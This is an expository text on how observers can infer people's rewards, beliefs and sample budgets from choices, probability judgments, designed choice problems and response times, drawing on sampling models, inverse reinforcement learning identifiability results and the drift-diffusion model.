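They develop a suggestion that Vul and colleagues made about Russian roulette, that people over-sample high-stakes outcomes. A player who samples outcomes in proportion to their odds would need to imagine 51 spins to be 99.99% sure of refusing to play. She would need almost 700,000 samples to have a 50% chance of imagining a one-in-a-million disaster, such as one that might result from riding a motorcycle without a helmet.

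Statisticians face a similar problem when they estimate averages by computer. In importance sampling, they draw outcomes from a convenient distribution q instead of the true distribution p, and then weight each outcome by p/q to compensate. Lieder and colleagues ask which q gives the most accurate estimate of an action's value. The estimate's expected squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. As the number of samples grows, the squared bias shrinks faster than the variance, so they choose the q that minimises the variance:

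q(o) ∝ p(o) · |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|.

Here Δu(o) is the reward from outcome o relative to not taking the action, and E[Δu] is its average under p. Likely outcomes come to mind more often, and so do outcomes that are much better or much worse than the average. Lieder and colleagues call this utility-weighted sampling.

The formula seems to require the person to know the average she is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues propose that memory provides a substitute, because each experience leaves a trace whose strength depends on how far its reward was from a reference point set by past experience. A gambler may therefore recall one win of $1,000 about as readily as more than a thousand losses of $1.

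Compared with taking the £5, winning the £100 gamble is worth +95 and losing it is worth −5. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the average is +5. The win is 90 from the average and the loss is 10 from it, and multiplying each distance by its probability gives 9 in both cases. The woman therefore imagines winning half the time, although she believes it happens one time in ten. The same would be true of any gamble with two outcomes, because the weighted distances above and below an average are always equal.

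To compensate, she gives each imagined win a weight of 0.2 and each imagined loss a weight of 1.8. The table shows how often she would take the gamble, calculated from these weights and the sampling rule at the start of the section. The calculation assumes she already knows the average she is sampling around, which makes the utility-weighted method look better than it is.

| Samples | Takes the gamble, sampling in proportion to belief | Takes the gamble, utility-weighted sampling |
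|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 27% | 88% |
| 5 | 41% | 81% |
| 10 | 65% | 83% |

With one sample, the weights have no effect because there is no other outcome to weigh it against. An observer who assumed that she sampled outcomes in proportion to her beliefs would take the 50% in the top row to mean that she expected to win half the time.

The observer would face a further difficulty if her reference point came from experience and did not move with the gamble. Suppose it stays at the value of the sure £5. By the same formula, she would imagine winning on 68% of her samples with a prize of £100 and on 81% with a prize of £200, even though she believes the chance of winning is 10% in both cases. Her sampling probabilities would then depend on her rewards as well as her beliefs, so the observer could no longer work them out from her beliefs alone.

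There is some evidence that people use utility-weighted sampling. Lieder and colleagues cite experiments in which people recalled extreme outcomes more readily than equally common moderate ones, overestimated how often the extreme ones occurred and gave them more weight in choices. The weight was greater where the memory bias was greater. Utility-weighted sampling is compatible with the clickers' neglect of rare events, because people cannot recall an outcome they have never seen. It is harder to reconcile with the first outcomes that Spicer and colleagues' participants typed, which followed the stated odds, because it should over-represent extreme outcomes from the start.

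### Asking people what they believe

An observer who can't infer a person's beliefs can ask about them, but the person may produce the answer by sampling. If the woman says that her chance of winning is 10%, her answer may therefore not rule out the explanations in which she believes it is 5% or 41%.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people draw N samples, count the S that favour the event, and then adjust the proportion to allow for how few samples they have. The reported probability is

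(S + β)/(N + 2β).

The adjustment is equivalent to adding β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count, so β measures the strength of the person's prior expectation. It is sensible because someone who draws one ball from an urn and finds it red should not conclude that every ball is red. With β = 1, she would estimate the share of red balls at two thirds.

Suppose the woman draws five samples and has β = 1. Her reports will average (5 × 0.1 + 1)/7, or 21%, although her underlying belief is 10%. Her lowest possible report is 14%, which she will give whenever no win comes to mind, or 59% of the time.

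If the observer takes the 21% at face value, he will make a worse mistake about her rewards than if he had not asked. He will think the gamble is worth £21 on average, yet she still usually prefers £5. To explain this by risk aversion, he needs a power below 0.51, whereas a power below 0.77 would have been enough before he asked.

He could try to undo the adjustment, but he can't tell from her average report how she arrived at it. With ten samples and β = 2, the average is (10 × 0.1 + 2)/14, which is again 21%, and the two averages are equal for every other belief too. Only the spread of her answers differs. The variance of a report is N·p(1 − p)/(N + 2β)², which is exactly twice as large for five samples and β = 1 as for ten samples and β = 2. At a belief of 10%, the standard deviations are 9.6 and 6.8 percentage points. He has to ask the same question several times to tell these cases apart.

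Sundh, Zhu and colleagues turn this into a method in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*. They compare the Bayesian Sampler with a rival account in which people make no adjustment but misread each sample with probability d, mistaking a dry day for a wet one or the reverse. The average report is then (1 − 2d)p + d. This equals the Bayesian Sampler's average when d = β/(N + 2β), so averages can determine d but not N and β separately.

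Again the variance separates them. If M is a person's average answer to a question, the Bayesian Sampler predicts

variance = [M(1 − M) − d(1 − d)]/N,

and the misreading account predicts the same thing without the term d(1 − d). Sundh and colleagues therefore plot variance against M(1 − M) across many questions and fit a straight line. Its slope is 1/N. An intercept below zero indicates that people adjust after sampling, and its size gives d and hence β. The analyst doesn't need to know what anyone believes, though each belief must stay the same between repetitions.

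In four experiments, participants answered each question three times. The questions were about the weather on a random day in England in three experiments, and about future events such as an early general election in the other. The intercept was below zero in all four. Estimates of N ranged from 2.7 to 6.7, and estimates of β from 0.24 to 0.35.

The estimated sample sizes depended heavily on the fitting method. Zhu and colleagues had analysed two of these data sets by matching the whole distribution of answers, and got median sample sizes of 10 and 48. The straight-line method gives 2.7 and 6.7 for the same data. On simulated participants with known sample sizes, Zhu and colleagues' method overestimated by about 20 samples on average and the straight-line method by less than one, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller figures.

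With the fitted values, a belief of 10% would produce an average report between 13% and 16%, so the distortion is probably milder than in the example of the woman. The observer can remove it by subtracting d from her average report and dividing the result by 1 − 2d.

The observer would have less reliable evidence about any one person, because only 76 of the 323 participants had an intercept statistically distinguishable from zero on their own data. If people remember their earlier answers or reuse old samples, their reports will vary too little and the observer will overestimate N. The correction also assumes that people adjust towards 50%. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*, by Tee, Sundh and colleagues, studied people's estimates of the probabilities of dice rolls and found a pull towards low values instead. A version of the model with an asymmetric prior can accommodate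 this, but it gives the observer another unknown to estimate.

Suppose he establishes that the woman believes the chance is 10% and draws five samples when she judges it. If she also draws five when she chooses, linear rewards predict that she will take the gamble 41% of the time. This matches her choices, so he no longer needs to assume that she dislikes risk.

The main weakness of using a person's judgments to infer the beliefs behind her choices is that she may draw five samples to answer a question and only one to make a choice. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) propose a single sampling process for probability judgments, choices and response times, but that process may not run equally long in each task. Asking the question might also affect the choice, because she could reuse the samples she drew to answer it. Fox and Hadar varied whether their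 students judged or chose first, which is a sensible precaution.

### Adding gambles with known odds

An experimenter can supply beliefs instead of asking for them. She includes some gambles with stated probabilities, works out the person's rewards from their choices among these gambles, and then returns to the options whose probabilities the person had to judge. Helzner proves when this works for someone who applies the logistic choice rule to expected reward.

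Helzner addresses the difficulty that an option's expected reward mixes beliefs and rewards. Suppose the worst of three outcomes has a reward of 0, the best has a reward of 1, and a person's choices show that an option is worth 0.3. He may give the middle outcome a probability of 40% and the best 10%, and value the middle one at 0.5. Or he could give the middle outcome the same probability but the best 20%, and value the middle one at 0.25. Both combinations give an expected reward of 0.3, so they lead to the same choices.

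Stating the odds removes this freedom. Let the worst outcome be worth 0 and the best be worth 1. Suppose that 62% of the time he chooses a 50% chance of the best outcome over a 25% chance of it, with the worst outcome otherwise. The log-odds of that choice are 0.5 and the gap in expected reward is 0.25, so his sensitivity to reward (one divided by the temperature) must be 2. If he also chooses the middle outcome for certain over the 50% chance 55% of the time, the log-odds are 0.2. Dividing by 2 gives a gap of 0.1, and since the gamble is worth 0.5, the middle outcome is worth 0.6.

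In general, the gambles must differ in enough independent ways. With K outcomes, the experimenter needs at least K gambles, none redundant given the others, and a chain of comparisons connecting them. Even a thousand gambles that mix only the best and worst outcomes would give no information about the middle one. When these conditions hold, the choices determine both the rewards and the sensitivity, although Helzner's simulations show that a realistic number of choices may determine the rewards only loosely.

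Beliefs are harder to recover. With only two possible outcomes, an option's expected reward is the probability that the person assigns to the better outcome, so knowing the reward scale and the sensitivity is enough to recover it. With three or more outcomes, many different beliefs give the same expected reward, so the experimenter has to assume that beliefs about different options have something in common.

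Helzner assumes that people form beliefs by weighting an option's features, using the same weights for every option. With K outcomes and D features, there are (K − 1) × D free weights, while R different options provide at most R − 1 independent comparisons of expected reward. One of Helzner's designs has three outcomes, five features and 15 options, which gives ten weights and up to 14 comparisons. In numerical checks at 20 settings of the weights, the choices could in principle determine all ten weights, at least locally, meaning that no small change in the weights would leave every choice probability the same.

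The other designs fail this test. Helzner had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, choose among 30 insurance claims and among 30 gambles on urns, and described each item by 32 numerical features. This gives 64 weights for the claims and 96 for the urns, but 29 comparisons in each case. More choices among the same items would not help, because some changes in belief do not affect any of those choices.

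The proofs also assume that a person is equally sensitive to differences in reward whether the odds are stated or judged. Helzner calls this a substantive assumption that experimenters could test. Someone who deliberates with few samples might well violate it. If the woman samples when she judges the odds herself but multiplies rewards by the odds when someone states them, her choices will be noisy when she judges the odds and consistent when they are stated.

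She may also keep sampling when the odds are stated, in which case stating them fixes her beliefs but not how many samples she draws. If she draws one sample per choice and chooses between a sure £5 and a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of £100, she takes the £5 90%, 50% or 10% of the time, respectively. With rewards scaled so that £0 is 0 and £100 is 1, the logistic rule fits all three rates perfectly, with a sensitivity of about 5.5 and a reward of 0.5 for the £5.

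The observer would conclude that £5 is worth half as much to her as £100, when it is worth a twentieth as much. His gambles satisfy Helzner's condition, and everyone knew the odds. He is wrong because he used the logistic rule, and her choices do not depend on expected reward.

He could get a hint by offering her another choice, between a sure £5 and a 25% chance of £100. His fitted rule predicts that she will take the £5 80% of the time, but she will take it 75% of the time, a difference he could detect with several hundred choices. He would learn more by raising the sure payment to £50. Someone who valued money as he supposes would then take it more often, but she would choose exactly as before.

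## Designing choice problems that reveal more

An observer who picks the problems can learn much more than one who only counts choices. If he raises the woman's sure payment from £5 to £50 and she goes on choosing exactly as before, he learns something he could not have learned by repeating the £5 problem, however many times he did so. But even if he could set any problem and repeat it forever, he could not infer her rewards from her choices without assuming something about how she turns rewards into choices.

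### Why more choices are not enough

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any policy if the observer is free to choose the planner.

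To prove this, suppose the driver takes the bridge when it is clear and the tunnel when it isn't. We can pair any reward, such as a love of traffic jams, with a planner that produces those same choices whatever the reward is. Together they predict everything she does.

Another odd explanation gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else. A third reverses both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation. In it, she hates arriving on time, but her planner always picks the action that is worst by her own standards, so she arrives on time anyway.

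Watching a person in more environments doesn't reveal her reward if the observer doesn't know how she plans. In any city, a driver who wants to be punctual and plans well will look for the fastest road, and so will a driver who hates punctuality but always chooses whatever serves her goals worst. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that if the observer knows the person always acts optimally, enough suitable environments determine the reward, apart from its scale and zero point.

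This ambiguity matters to anyone who has to act for the driver. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever a helper does, the helper's loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the driver's behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to dismiss the perverse driver. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation that fits the policy can generate it with one short extra instruction, which is to run the planner on the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. The absurd explanations consist of little more than the policy, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible explanation adds only two minus signs, so the reversed version is barely longer than the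 original.

The point about minus signs is hard to dispute if we measure length in an ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. They argue that an account of human error would need a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, we can't use simplicity to determine whether the driver loves or hates punctuality.

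People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to value and how they tend to go wrong. The few-sample model is such an assumption. In it, the driver takes whichever road does better on her samples, which rules out the perverse driver from the start.

### Recovering rewards when the planner is known

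Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, but they assume that the observer already knows the planner. Under this assumption, they prove that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to the same constant added to every reward. The person follows the logistic choice rule, applied to the total of immediate and future rewards. The observer knows the temperature and the discount factor γ, which is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step it lies in the future.

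Even with all this knowledge, one environment is not enough. Suppose a commuter can go home by train or take a bus that stops at a market. If he takes the bus, he may enjoy the ride, or he may only want to reach the market. Cao and colleagues show that every reward function consistent with his choices has the form

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′), summed over s′.

Here f(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, π(a|s) is how often the person takes that action there, λ is the temperature, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, and v(s) is the total value of being in situation s. Whatever v the observer chooses, the formula returns rewards that predict exactly the same choices. With n situations and m actions in each, the observer wants to know n × m rewards. The choice rates in each situation must add up to one, so they supply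 only n × (m − 1) independent numbers, which leaves one unknown per situation.

Observing the commuter in a second environment, with a different discount factor γ, can separate how much he likes the bus ride from how much he values the market it leads to. Let d be how much more he enjoys the bus ride than the train ride, and let w be the value of the market, which he reaches one step later. With a temperature of 1, his log-odds of taking the bus are d + γw. If he takes it 69% of the time when γ is 0.9 and 60% of the time when γ is 0.5, the log-odds are about 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting one equation from the other gives w = 1, and then d = −0.1. He slightly prefers the train ride but usually takes the bus to reach the market. In a laboratory game, the experimenter could vary γ by changing the chance that the game continues after each step.

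The environments have to differ enough that small errors in the estimated log-odds don't cause large errors in w. If the two discount factors were 0.9 and 0.88, an error of 0.02 in the difference between the estimated log-odds would change w by 1. With 0.9 and 0.5, the same error would change w by 0.05. Cao and colleagues make the same point about the general case, where the observer solves a system of linear equations and similar environments make the solution unstable.

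A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Suppose a game ends after a fixed number of steps, its rewards don't change over time, and the observer knows what each final position is worth. In the last step, the player has no later choices to prepare for, so his choices show how he ranks the actions themselves. His earlier choices then show how much he values the situations those actions lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the rewards up to a constant if the player can reach every situation and his actions lead to sufficiently varied ones.

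The two theorems are compatible because Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, while Cao and colleagues allow only one. If the perverse driver took part in a two-environment experiment, someone using Cao and colleagues' method would conclude that she loves punctuality, and nothing in the data would reveal the mistake. They would also need to know the temperature to determine the scale of the rewards.

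An observer therefore needs to know what happens when his assumed planner is slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how ambiguous the reward remains under each of the most common models of behaviour. They also state exactly how a person may depart from each model without leading the observer to faulty conclusions. The woman who draws one sample departs from the logistic rule in a harmful way, since the rule made it look as if she valued £5 half as much as £100.

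### Changing the prize relative to the sure amount

An observer who assumes that people draw samples and pick the option with the higher average still has to infer how many samples they draw, their beliefs and their rewards. Suppose he offers a woman a choice between a sure amount and a gamble whose odds she has to judge for herself. One explanation of her choices is that she draws five samples, believes she has a 10% chance of winning and values every pound equally. Another is that she draws two samples, believes the chance is 23.2% and values x pounds at x^0.43.

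Both explanations predict that she will gamble 41% of the time whenever the prize is more than five times the sure amount. With five samples, a single imagined win makes the gamble's average a fifth of the prize. With two, a single win makes the average half the reward of the prize, but her reward grows so slowly with money that this equals the reward of about a fifth of the prize money. The observer would therefore learn nothing by raising the prize further.

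Lowering the prize separates the explanations. As the prize falls, the woman who draws five samples needs to imagine two wins, then three, then four, while the woman who draws two needs both to be wins at any prize above the sure amount.

| Prize as a multiple of the sure amount | Five samples, belief 10%, linear reward | Two samples, belief 23.2%, reward = amount^0.43 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5 | 41% | 41% |
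| 2.5 to 5 | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| 1.67 to 2.5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 1.25 to 1.67 | 0.05% | 5.4% |

With a prize of twice the sure amount, 200 choices would include about two gambles under one explanation and about eleven under the other. These figures are calculated from the sampling rule, not measured in an experiment. The useful problems are ones an experimenter might leave out as too easy, because nearly everyone should take the sure amount. Multiplying both payoffs by the same number would not help, because it leaves their ratio unchanged.

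An observer can compare possible problems before he runs any of them. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, use a standard measure called expected information gain:

EIG(ξ) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | D, ξ)].

Here θ stands for the unknown quantities, ξ for the design of the experiment and D for the data it will produce. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula subtracts the uncertainty the observer expects to have after the experiment from his uncertainty before it. If he considers the two explanations of the woman's choices equally likely, he starts with one bit of uncertainty. He can then expect to gain almost no information from a choice with a prize of 20 times the sure amount, 0.002 bits from one with three times the sure amount, and 0.014 bits from one with twice the sure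 amount.

The observer can learn far more by switching to a gamble that the woman knows pays out half the time. If she draws five samples, her rate of gambling climbs in steps from 3% to 19%, 50%, 81% and 97% as the prize rises from just above the sure amount. If she draws two, the only steps are 25% and 75%. Two samples could also produce the 97% at the top if she doubted the stated odds and believed her chance of winning was 82%. But then she would gamble 68% of the time, instead of 3%, when the prize is barely above the sure amount, so a handful of choices would show which explanation is right. One such choice provides 0.38 bits of information, about 27 times as much as the best of the three problems above.

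The steps also let the observer separate the unknowns. Their heights depend only on her belief and her budget, and their number equals her budget for any reward that rises with money and is zero for winning nothing. The observer can then infer her rewards from the prizes at which the steps occur, without assuming that her rewards follow a power law or any other curve. If she draws five samples, the highest step comes at the prize she values five times as much as the sure amount, and the next at the prize she values two and a half times as much.

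This works only if her budget stays the same. Suppose she values every pound equally and draws two samples on half of the trials and five on the other half. The observer would then find six steps and might conclude that she draws six samples. He could catch the mistake at the top step, where she gambles 86% of the time but someone who draws six samples would gamble 98% of the time. If her valuations also shift a little from trial to trial, the steps will blur into a smooth curve, and he may not be able to count them.

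### Making the better option harder to find

An observer can also hold rewards fixed and change how much thought it takes to find the better option. Suppose a visitor can walk five minutes to a café or five minutes to a restaurant she likes more. In one layout she can see the restaurant from where she stands, and in another it is several turns away, though the walk is just as long. If she knows how good each option is but chooses with some randomness, she should pick the restaurant equally often in both layouts. If she thinks only two turns ahead, she will pick it when she can see it and miss it when she can't.

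Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, use this idea to estimate rewards and budgets together. In their model, a person searches for a good plan until a computation budget runs out. This budget, which could be the number of moves the person looks ahead, limits thinking in a similar way to a cap on the number of imagined outcomes. The observer doesn't know the budget behind each choice, so they average the model's predictions over possible budgets, weighted by how likely each one is. This takes little extra computation if the search produces a usable answer at every stage, because running it once to the largest budget also gives the answers for all the smaller ones.

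Jacob and colleagues first tried the model on five simulated people in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The five people looked 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 moves ahead, respectively. The model recovered these planning budgets almost perfectly. It correctly predicted 44% of moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a logistic model that treated mistakes as noise. The logistic model also assigned everyone much the same temperature, although one person looked 20 times as far ahead as another.

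The evidence is weaker for the rewards, which an observer would most want to know. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining prediction errors come entirely from errors in the estimated rewards. Some must have another source, because the simulated people chose partly at random and even the true rewards would not predict every move. But Jacob and colleagues do not report how close the estimated rewards came to the true ones, so good recovery of the budgets does not guarantee that the rewards were right. The test also favoured the model, because it searched the mazes in the same way as the simulated people.

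Jacob and colleagues then studied human chess players. They learned how good each position is from about six million moves, then used a smaller set of games to estimate how long players searched. The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as we would expect if they measure thinking. When it grouped players by strength, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, compared with 43.8% for an existing method that instead estimates how far players depart from their first instincts. The gain is small, and the study does not show that choices can reveal rewards and budgets together, because the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win and fixed the values of positions before estimating any budgets.

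Failed plans can be especially revealing. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a player who wants a blue gem behind locked doors. She uses her only key to get closer to it, then finds that she needed to collect two other keys first. An observer who assumes that people pursue only goals they can reach would have to rule out the blue gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead assume that the player searches within a random budget, carries out a partial plan, and then searches again with a new random budget. Their method can then infer that she wanted the blue gem but did not look far enough ahead. The locked doors matter because a short-sighted player would not make this mistake in an open room.

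Dubey and colleagues asked which environments best reveal how people plan. Their simulated people explored branching trees in which each junction hid a gain or loss of 2 or 4 points. Before choosing a path, they could click on junctions to reveal their values, losing one point per click. An observer had to infer how many steps ahead each person planned (one, two or three) and how many revealed values the person could remember (two or five). In a two-level tree, the observer identified the right combination 17% of the time, no better than guessing among the six possibilities. In trees with three, four and five levels, the observer succeeded 65%, 80% and 88% of the time.

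Deeper trees were best by some measures, but the three-level tree usually gave the most information per click, which matters if participants have little time. Dubey and colleagues report that, with the two-level tree, the method perfectly identified people with both the shortest planning horizon and the smaller memory. They suggest this is because simple strategies are easy to recognise in small environments. A more likely explanation is that the two-level tree gave no information, so the method returned the same answer every time. It would then be right for one of the six types of person, which exactly matches the overall success rate.

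The observer in this study knew the rewards and saw every click as well as the final choice, advantages he would often lack. Among these few trees, picking the largest one did as well as Dubey and colleagues' method for estimating information gain. Estimating information gain should be more useful when an experimenter can't guess which problems are best.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) estimate both rewards and foresight from the behaviour of real people. In one task, 52 participants crossed a simulated road, and in another, 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. They assume that each group shares one reward function, but that how far ahead people look can change from moment to moment. Their model correctly predicted 65% of actions in new road-crossing episodes and 72% in new highway episodes.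 A standard model that assumes people plan over the full future predicted 55% and 63%.

A model can predict choices better and still infer the wrong rewards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that different pairs of rewards and planners can produce the same behaviour, so an observer has to assume something about planning. They also estimate the rewards first, giving every planning depth equal weight, and then work out which depth best fits each situation. What they learn about depth therefore can't correct a mistake in the rewards.

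### Linking several choices

So far we have treated each choice as separate evidence, but the pattern across several choices by the same person can show whether the person based them on the same sample.

Vul and colleagues describe an example from category learning. Participants studied objects from two categories, A and B, and then classified new ones. In 2008, Noah Goodman and colleagues reanalysed data from more than 100 participants. On average, people classified each object as A about as often as an ideal Bayesian model would predict. The model uses every possible rule for telling the categories apart, weighted by its probability. An observer who looked at one object at a time might have thought that everyone was weighing all the rules.

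The patterns across seven test objects did not fit this account, even when Goodman and colleagues allowed for random errors. They fitted better if each person had adopted one or a few rules and applied them to all the objects. Suppose two rules are equally plausible, and one puts all seven objects in A while the other puts them all in B. If each person samples a new rule for every object, only one person in 64 will put all seven in the same category, whereas everyone will if each person samples one rule and keeps it. In both cases, half of the participants will call any given object A.

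An observer can use the same idea to measure a sample budget. Economists often give people a list of choices between one gamble and a range of sure amounts. Suppose the gamble is a 10% chance of £100 and the sure amounts are £5, £15, £25 and so on up to £95. If the woman draws five samples and uses them for the whole list, she will prefer the gamble to every amount below her sample average, which can only be a multiple of £20. On 59% of lists she will draw no wins and always take the sure amount. On 33% her average will be £20 and she will switch to the sure amount at £25, and on 7% her average will be £40 and she will switch at £45.

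The rival explanation, that she draws two samples and believes the chance of winning is 23.2%, predicts nearly the same behaviour up to £20. But it also predicts that on 5% of lists she will imagine two wins and prefer the gamble even to £95. Someone with five samples and linear rewards would do that once in 100,000 lists, but would sometimes switch at £40, which someone with two samples would never do. So the first list on which she does either practically settles the question. On average, this would take about 14 lists if she draws five samples and 19 if she draws two.

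The list also tests whether she reuses her samples. If she draws new ones for every line, she will sometimes take a sure £5 and then turn down a sure £15. A list without such reversals is weaker evidence that she reuses samples, since she may adjust her answers to look consistent.

Correlated choices can have other causes as well. Suppose the driver compares the bridge with both the tunnel and a ferry on the same morning, and picks the bridge 70% of the time in each comparison. If the choices are independent, she will pick it both times on 49% of mornings. That figure could rise as high as 70% if she imagines one morning and uses it for both comparisons, but also if she is in the mood for bridges on some days. To separate these explanations, the observer could offer her a small bet on whether the bridge will be clear. If she avoids the bridge because she has just imagined an accident there,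 she should also bet that it won't be clear. A passing mood for tunnels would give her no reason to make that bet.

Another difficulty with a long series of problems is that people may learn as they go. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what she wants. They find that guarantees about the inferred rewards are possible under some assumptions about how she learns, and prove that no such guarantee is possible under others. An observer who gives the woman hundreds of price lists should therefore check whether her answers change over time before he pools them.

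Linked choices can also expose false beliefs and systematic mistakes. Suppose the driver heads for the bridge, sees a sign that it is closed, and turns back to the tunnel. If our model allows for false beliefs, we can infer that she thought the bridge was open and would have preferred it, whereas a model that treats every mistake as noise would class the detour as a random error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of models that interpret behaviour as planning based on beliefs that may be false, and another in which people must give something up to learn about their situation.

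Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman estimated people's preferences and their planning biases at the same time. The biases included short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting, in which people value rewards much more as they become immediate. Armstrong and Mindermann credit this work with showing why it is risky to treat all mistakes as noise. Random errors tend to average out over many choices, but someone who makes the same mistake every time will seem to want the result.

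Every evening, a man sets his alarm for six the next morning so that he can go running, but when it rings he turns it off and stays in bed. His morning choices alone suggest that he prefers to sleep, and his evening choices alone suggest that he prefers to run. Together they fit hyperbolic discounting well, and an observer who assumes that bias could estimate how strong it is and how much the man values running. But the choices would fit equally well if he was right to stay in bed and his mistake was setting the alarm. Observing more of the same choices would not show which one is the mistake.

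## Using response times to measure preference strength

An observer who can't change the options a person faces may still be able to time their decisions. Suppose the driver's neighbour now takes the bridge on 80% of his trips, and the observer also knows how long he hesitates at the turn-off. The 80% rate could come from a clear preference or from a slight one that he thinks about for longer. The observer can use the hesitation time to tell which, as long as the observer knows what makes him stop thinking.

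Under the threshold rule, he imagines mornings until one road leads by a margin of T samples. Each sample raises the bridge's lead by one with probability p and lowers it by one otherwise, so on average it changes the lead by 2p − 1. When he stops, the lead is T on 80% of trips and −T on the other 20%, which averages 0.6T. If P is his choice rate, the average number of samples must therefore be

T(2P − 1)/(2p − 1).

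The table applies this formula to three explanations of the same choice rate, assuming that each sample takes a quarter of a second.

| Margin, T | Chance that one sample favours the bridge | Average samples per choice | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.25 seconds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.6 | 0.9 seconds |
| 4 | 0.59 | 14 | 3.5 seconds |

Response times can easily distinguish these explanations even though the choice rate can't, but only if the observer knows how fast the person choosing samples. An average response time of 3.5 seconds also fits a margin of two if each sample takes about a second.

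### Recovering drift and boundary

Most researchers who model response times use the drift-diffusion model, a version of the threshold rule in which evidence changes continuously. Evidence for the bridge starts at zero and grows at an average speed v, called the drift. After t seconds it has grown by vt on average, plus random noise with a variance of t. The neighbour takes the bridge if the evidence reaches a before −a, and the tunnel if it reaches −a first. The boundary, a, is the amount of evidence he requires before choosing.

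The observer can recover both numbers from two equations. The first comes from the mirror-image argument for the threshold rule. Every path that ends at the bridge has a mirror image that ends at the tunnel, and the first is always exp(2av) times as likely, so

ln(P/(1 − P)) = 2av.

The second equation comes from averaging, as it did for whole samples. The evidence grows by v per second, and when he stops it averages a(2P − 1), so

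v/a = (2P − 1)/(average decision time).

If we score a bridge choice as +1 and a tunnel choice as −1, 2P − 1 is his average choice. The second equation therefore gives v/a as the average choice divided by the average decision time. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the same two relationships to estimate rewards, taking the reward difference between two options as the drift.

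When the neighbour takes the bridge 80% of the time, the log-odds are 1.386, so av = 0.693. If he takes one second on average to decide, v/a = 0.6. Multiplying av by v/a gives v² = 0.416, and dividing av by v/a gives a² = 1.155, so v = 0.64 and a = 1.07. If he takes four seconds instead, v/a = 0.15, which gives v = 0.32 and a = 2.15. The slower response time therefore implies that his preference for the bridge, relative to his noise, is half as strong (v) and that he requires twice as much evidence before choosing (a).

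The drift v is measured in units of the noise, whose variance the model fixes at one per second. An observer can't check this assumption from choices and response times. Suppose the neighbour draws n samples per second, and the bridge's advantage in reward has mean Δ and standard deviation σ in each sample. The drift is then √n · Δ/σ. It would double if the mean advantage doubled, if the standard deviation halved, or if he sampled four times as fast. With response times, the sample budget is no longer an unknown, but the speed of sampling is.

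Comparing several options for the same person is safer, because n and σ cancel if they stay the same. Suppose the neighbour takes the bridge over the tunnel on 69% of trips, after one second on average, and the bridge over a ferry on 84% of trips, after six seconds. The drifts are 0.39 for the tunnel comparison and 0.31 for the ferry comparison, so his preference for the bridge is weaker when the alternative is the ferry. His choice rates alone would suggest the opposite, because he requires more than twice as much evidence when the ferry is an option and therefore chooses more consistently. Without response times, an observer would have had to offer him the ferry and the tunnel directly to learn that he prefers the ferry.

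The second equation is also more robust than the first. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) proves that it still holds if the evidence starts at a random point on each trial, provided that the starting points average zero. This follows from the averaging argument, because such starting points don't change the average distance the evidence travels.

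Random starts do affect the first equation. Suppose the neighbour starts halfway to the bridge boundary on half of his trips and halfway to the tunnel boundary on the other half. With av = 0.693, he would take the bridge 73% of the time instead of 80%. An observer who assumed that he always started at zero would recover v/a correctly but underestimate the drift by 15%.

### Time spent reading and moving

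A recorded response time includes the time a person takes to read the options, understand them and press a button, as well as the time they take to decide. Researchers call this extra time non-decision time, and if an observer doesn't subtract it, people will seem to have weaker preferences than they do.

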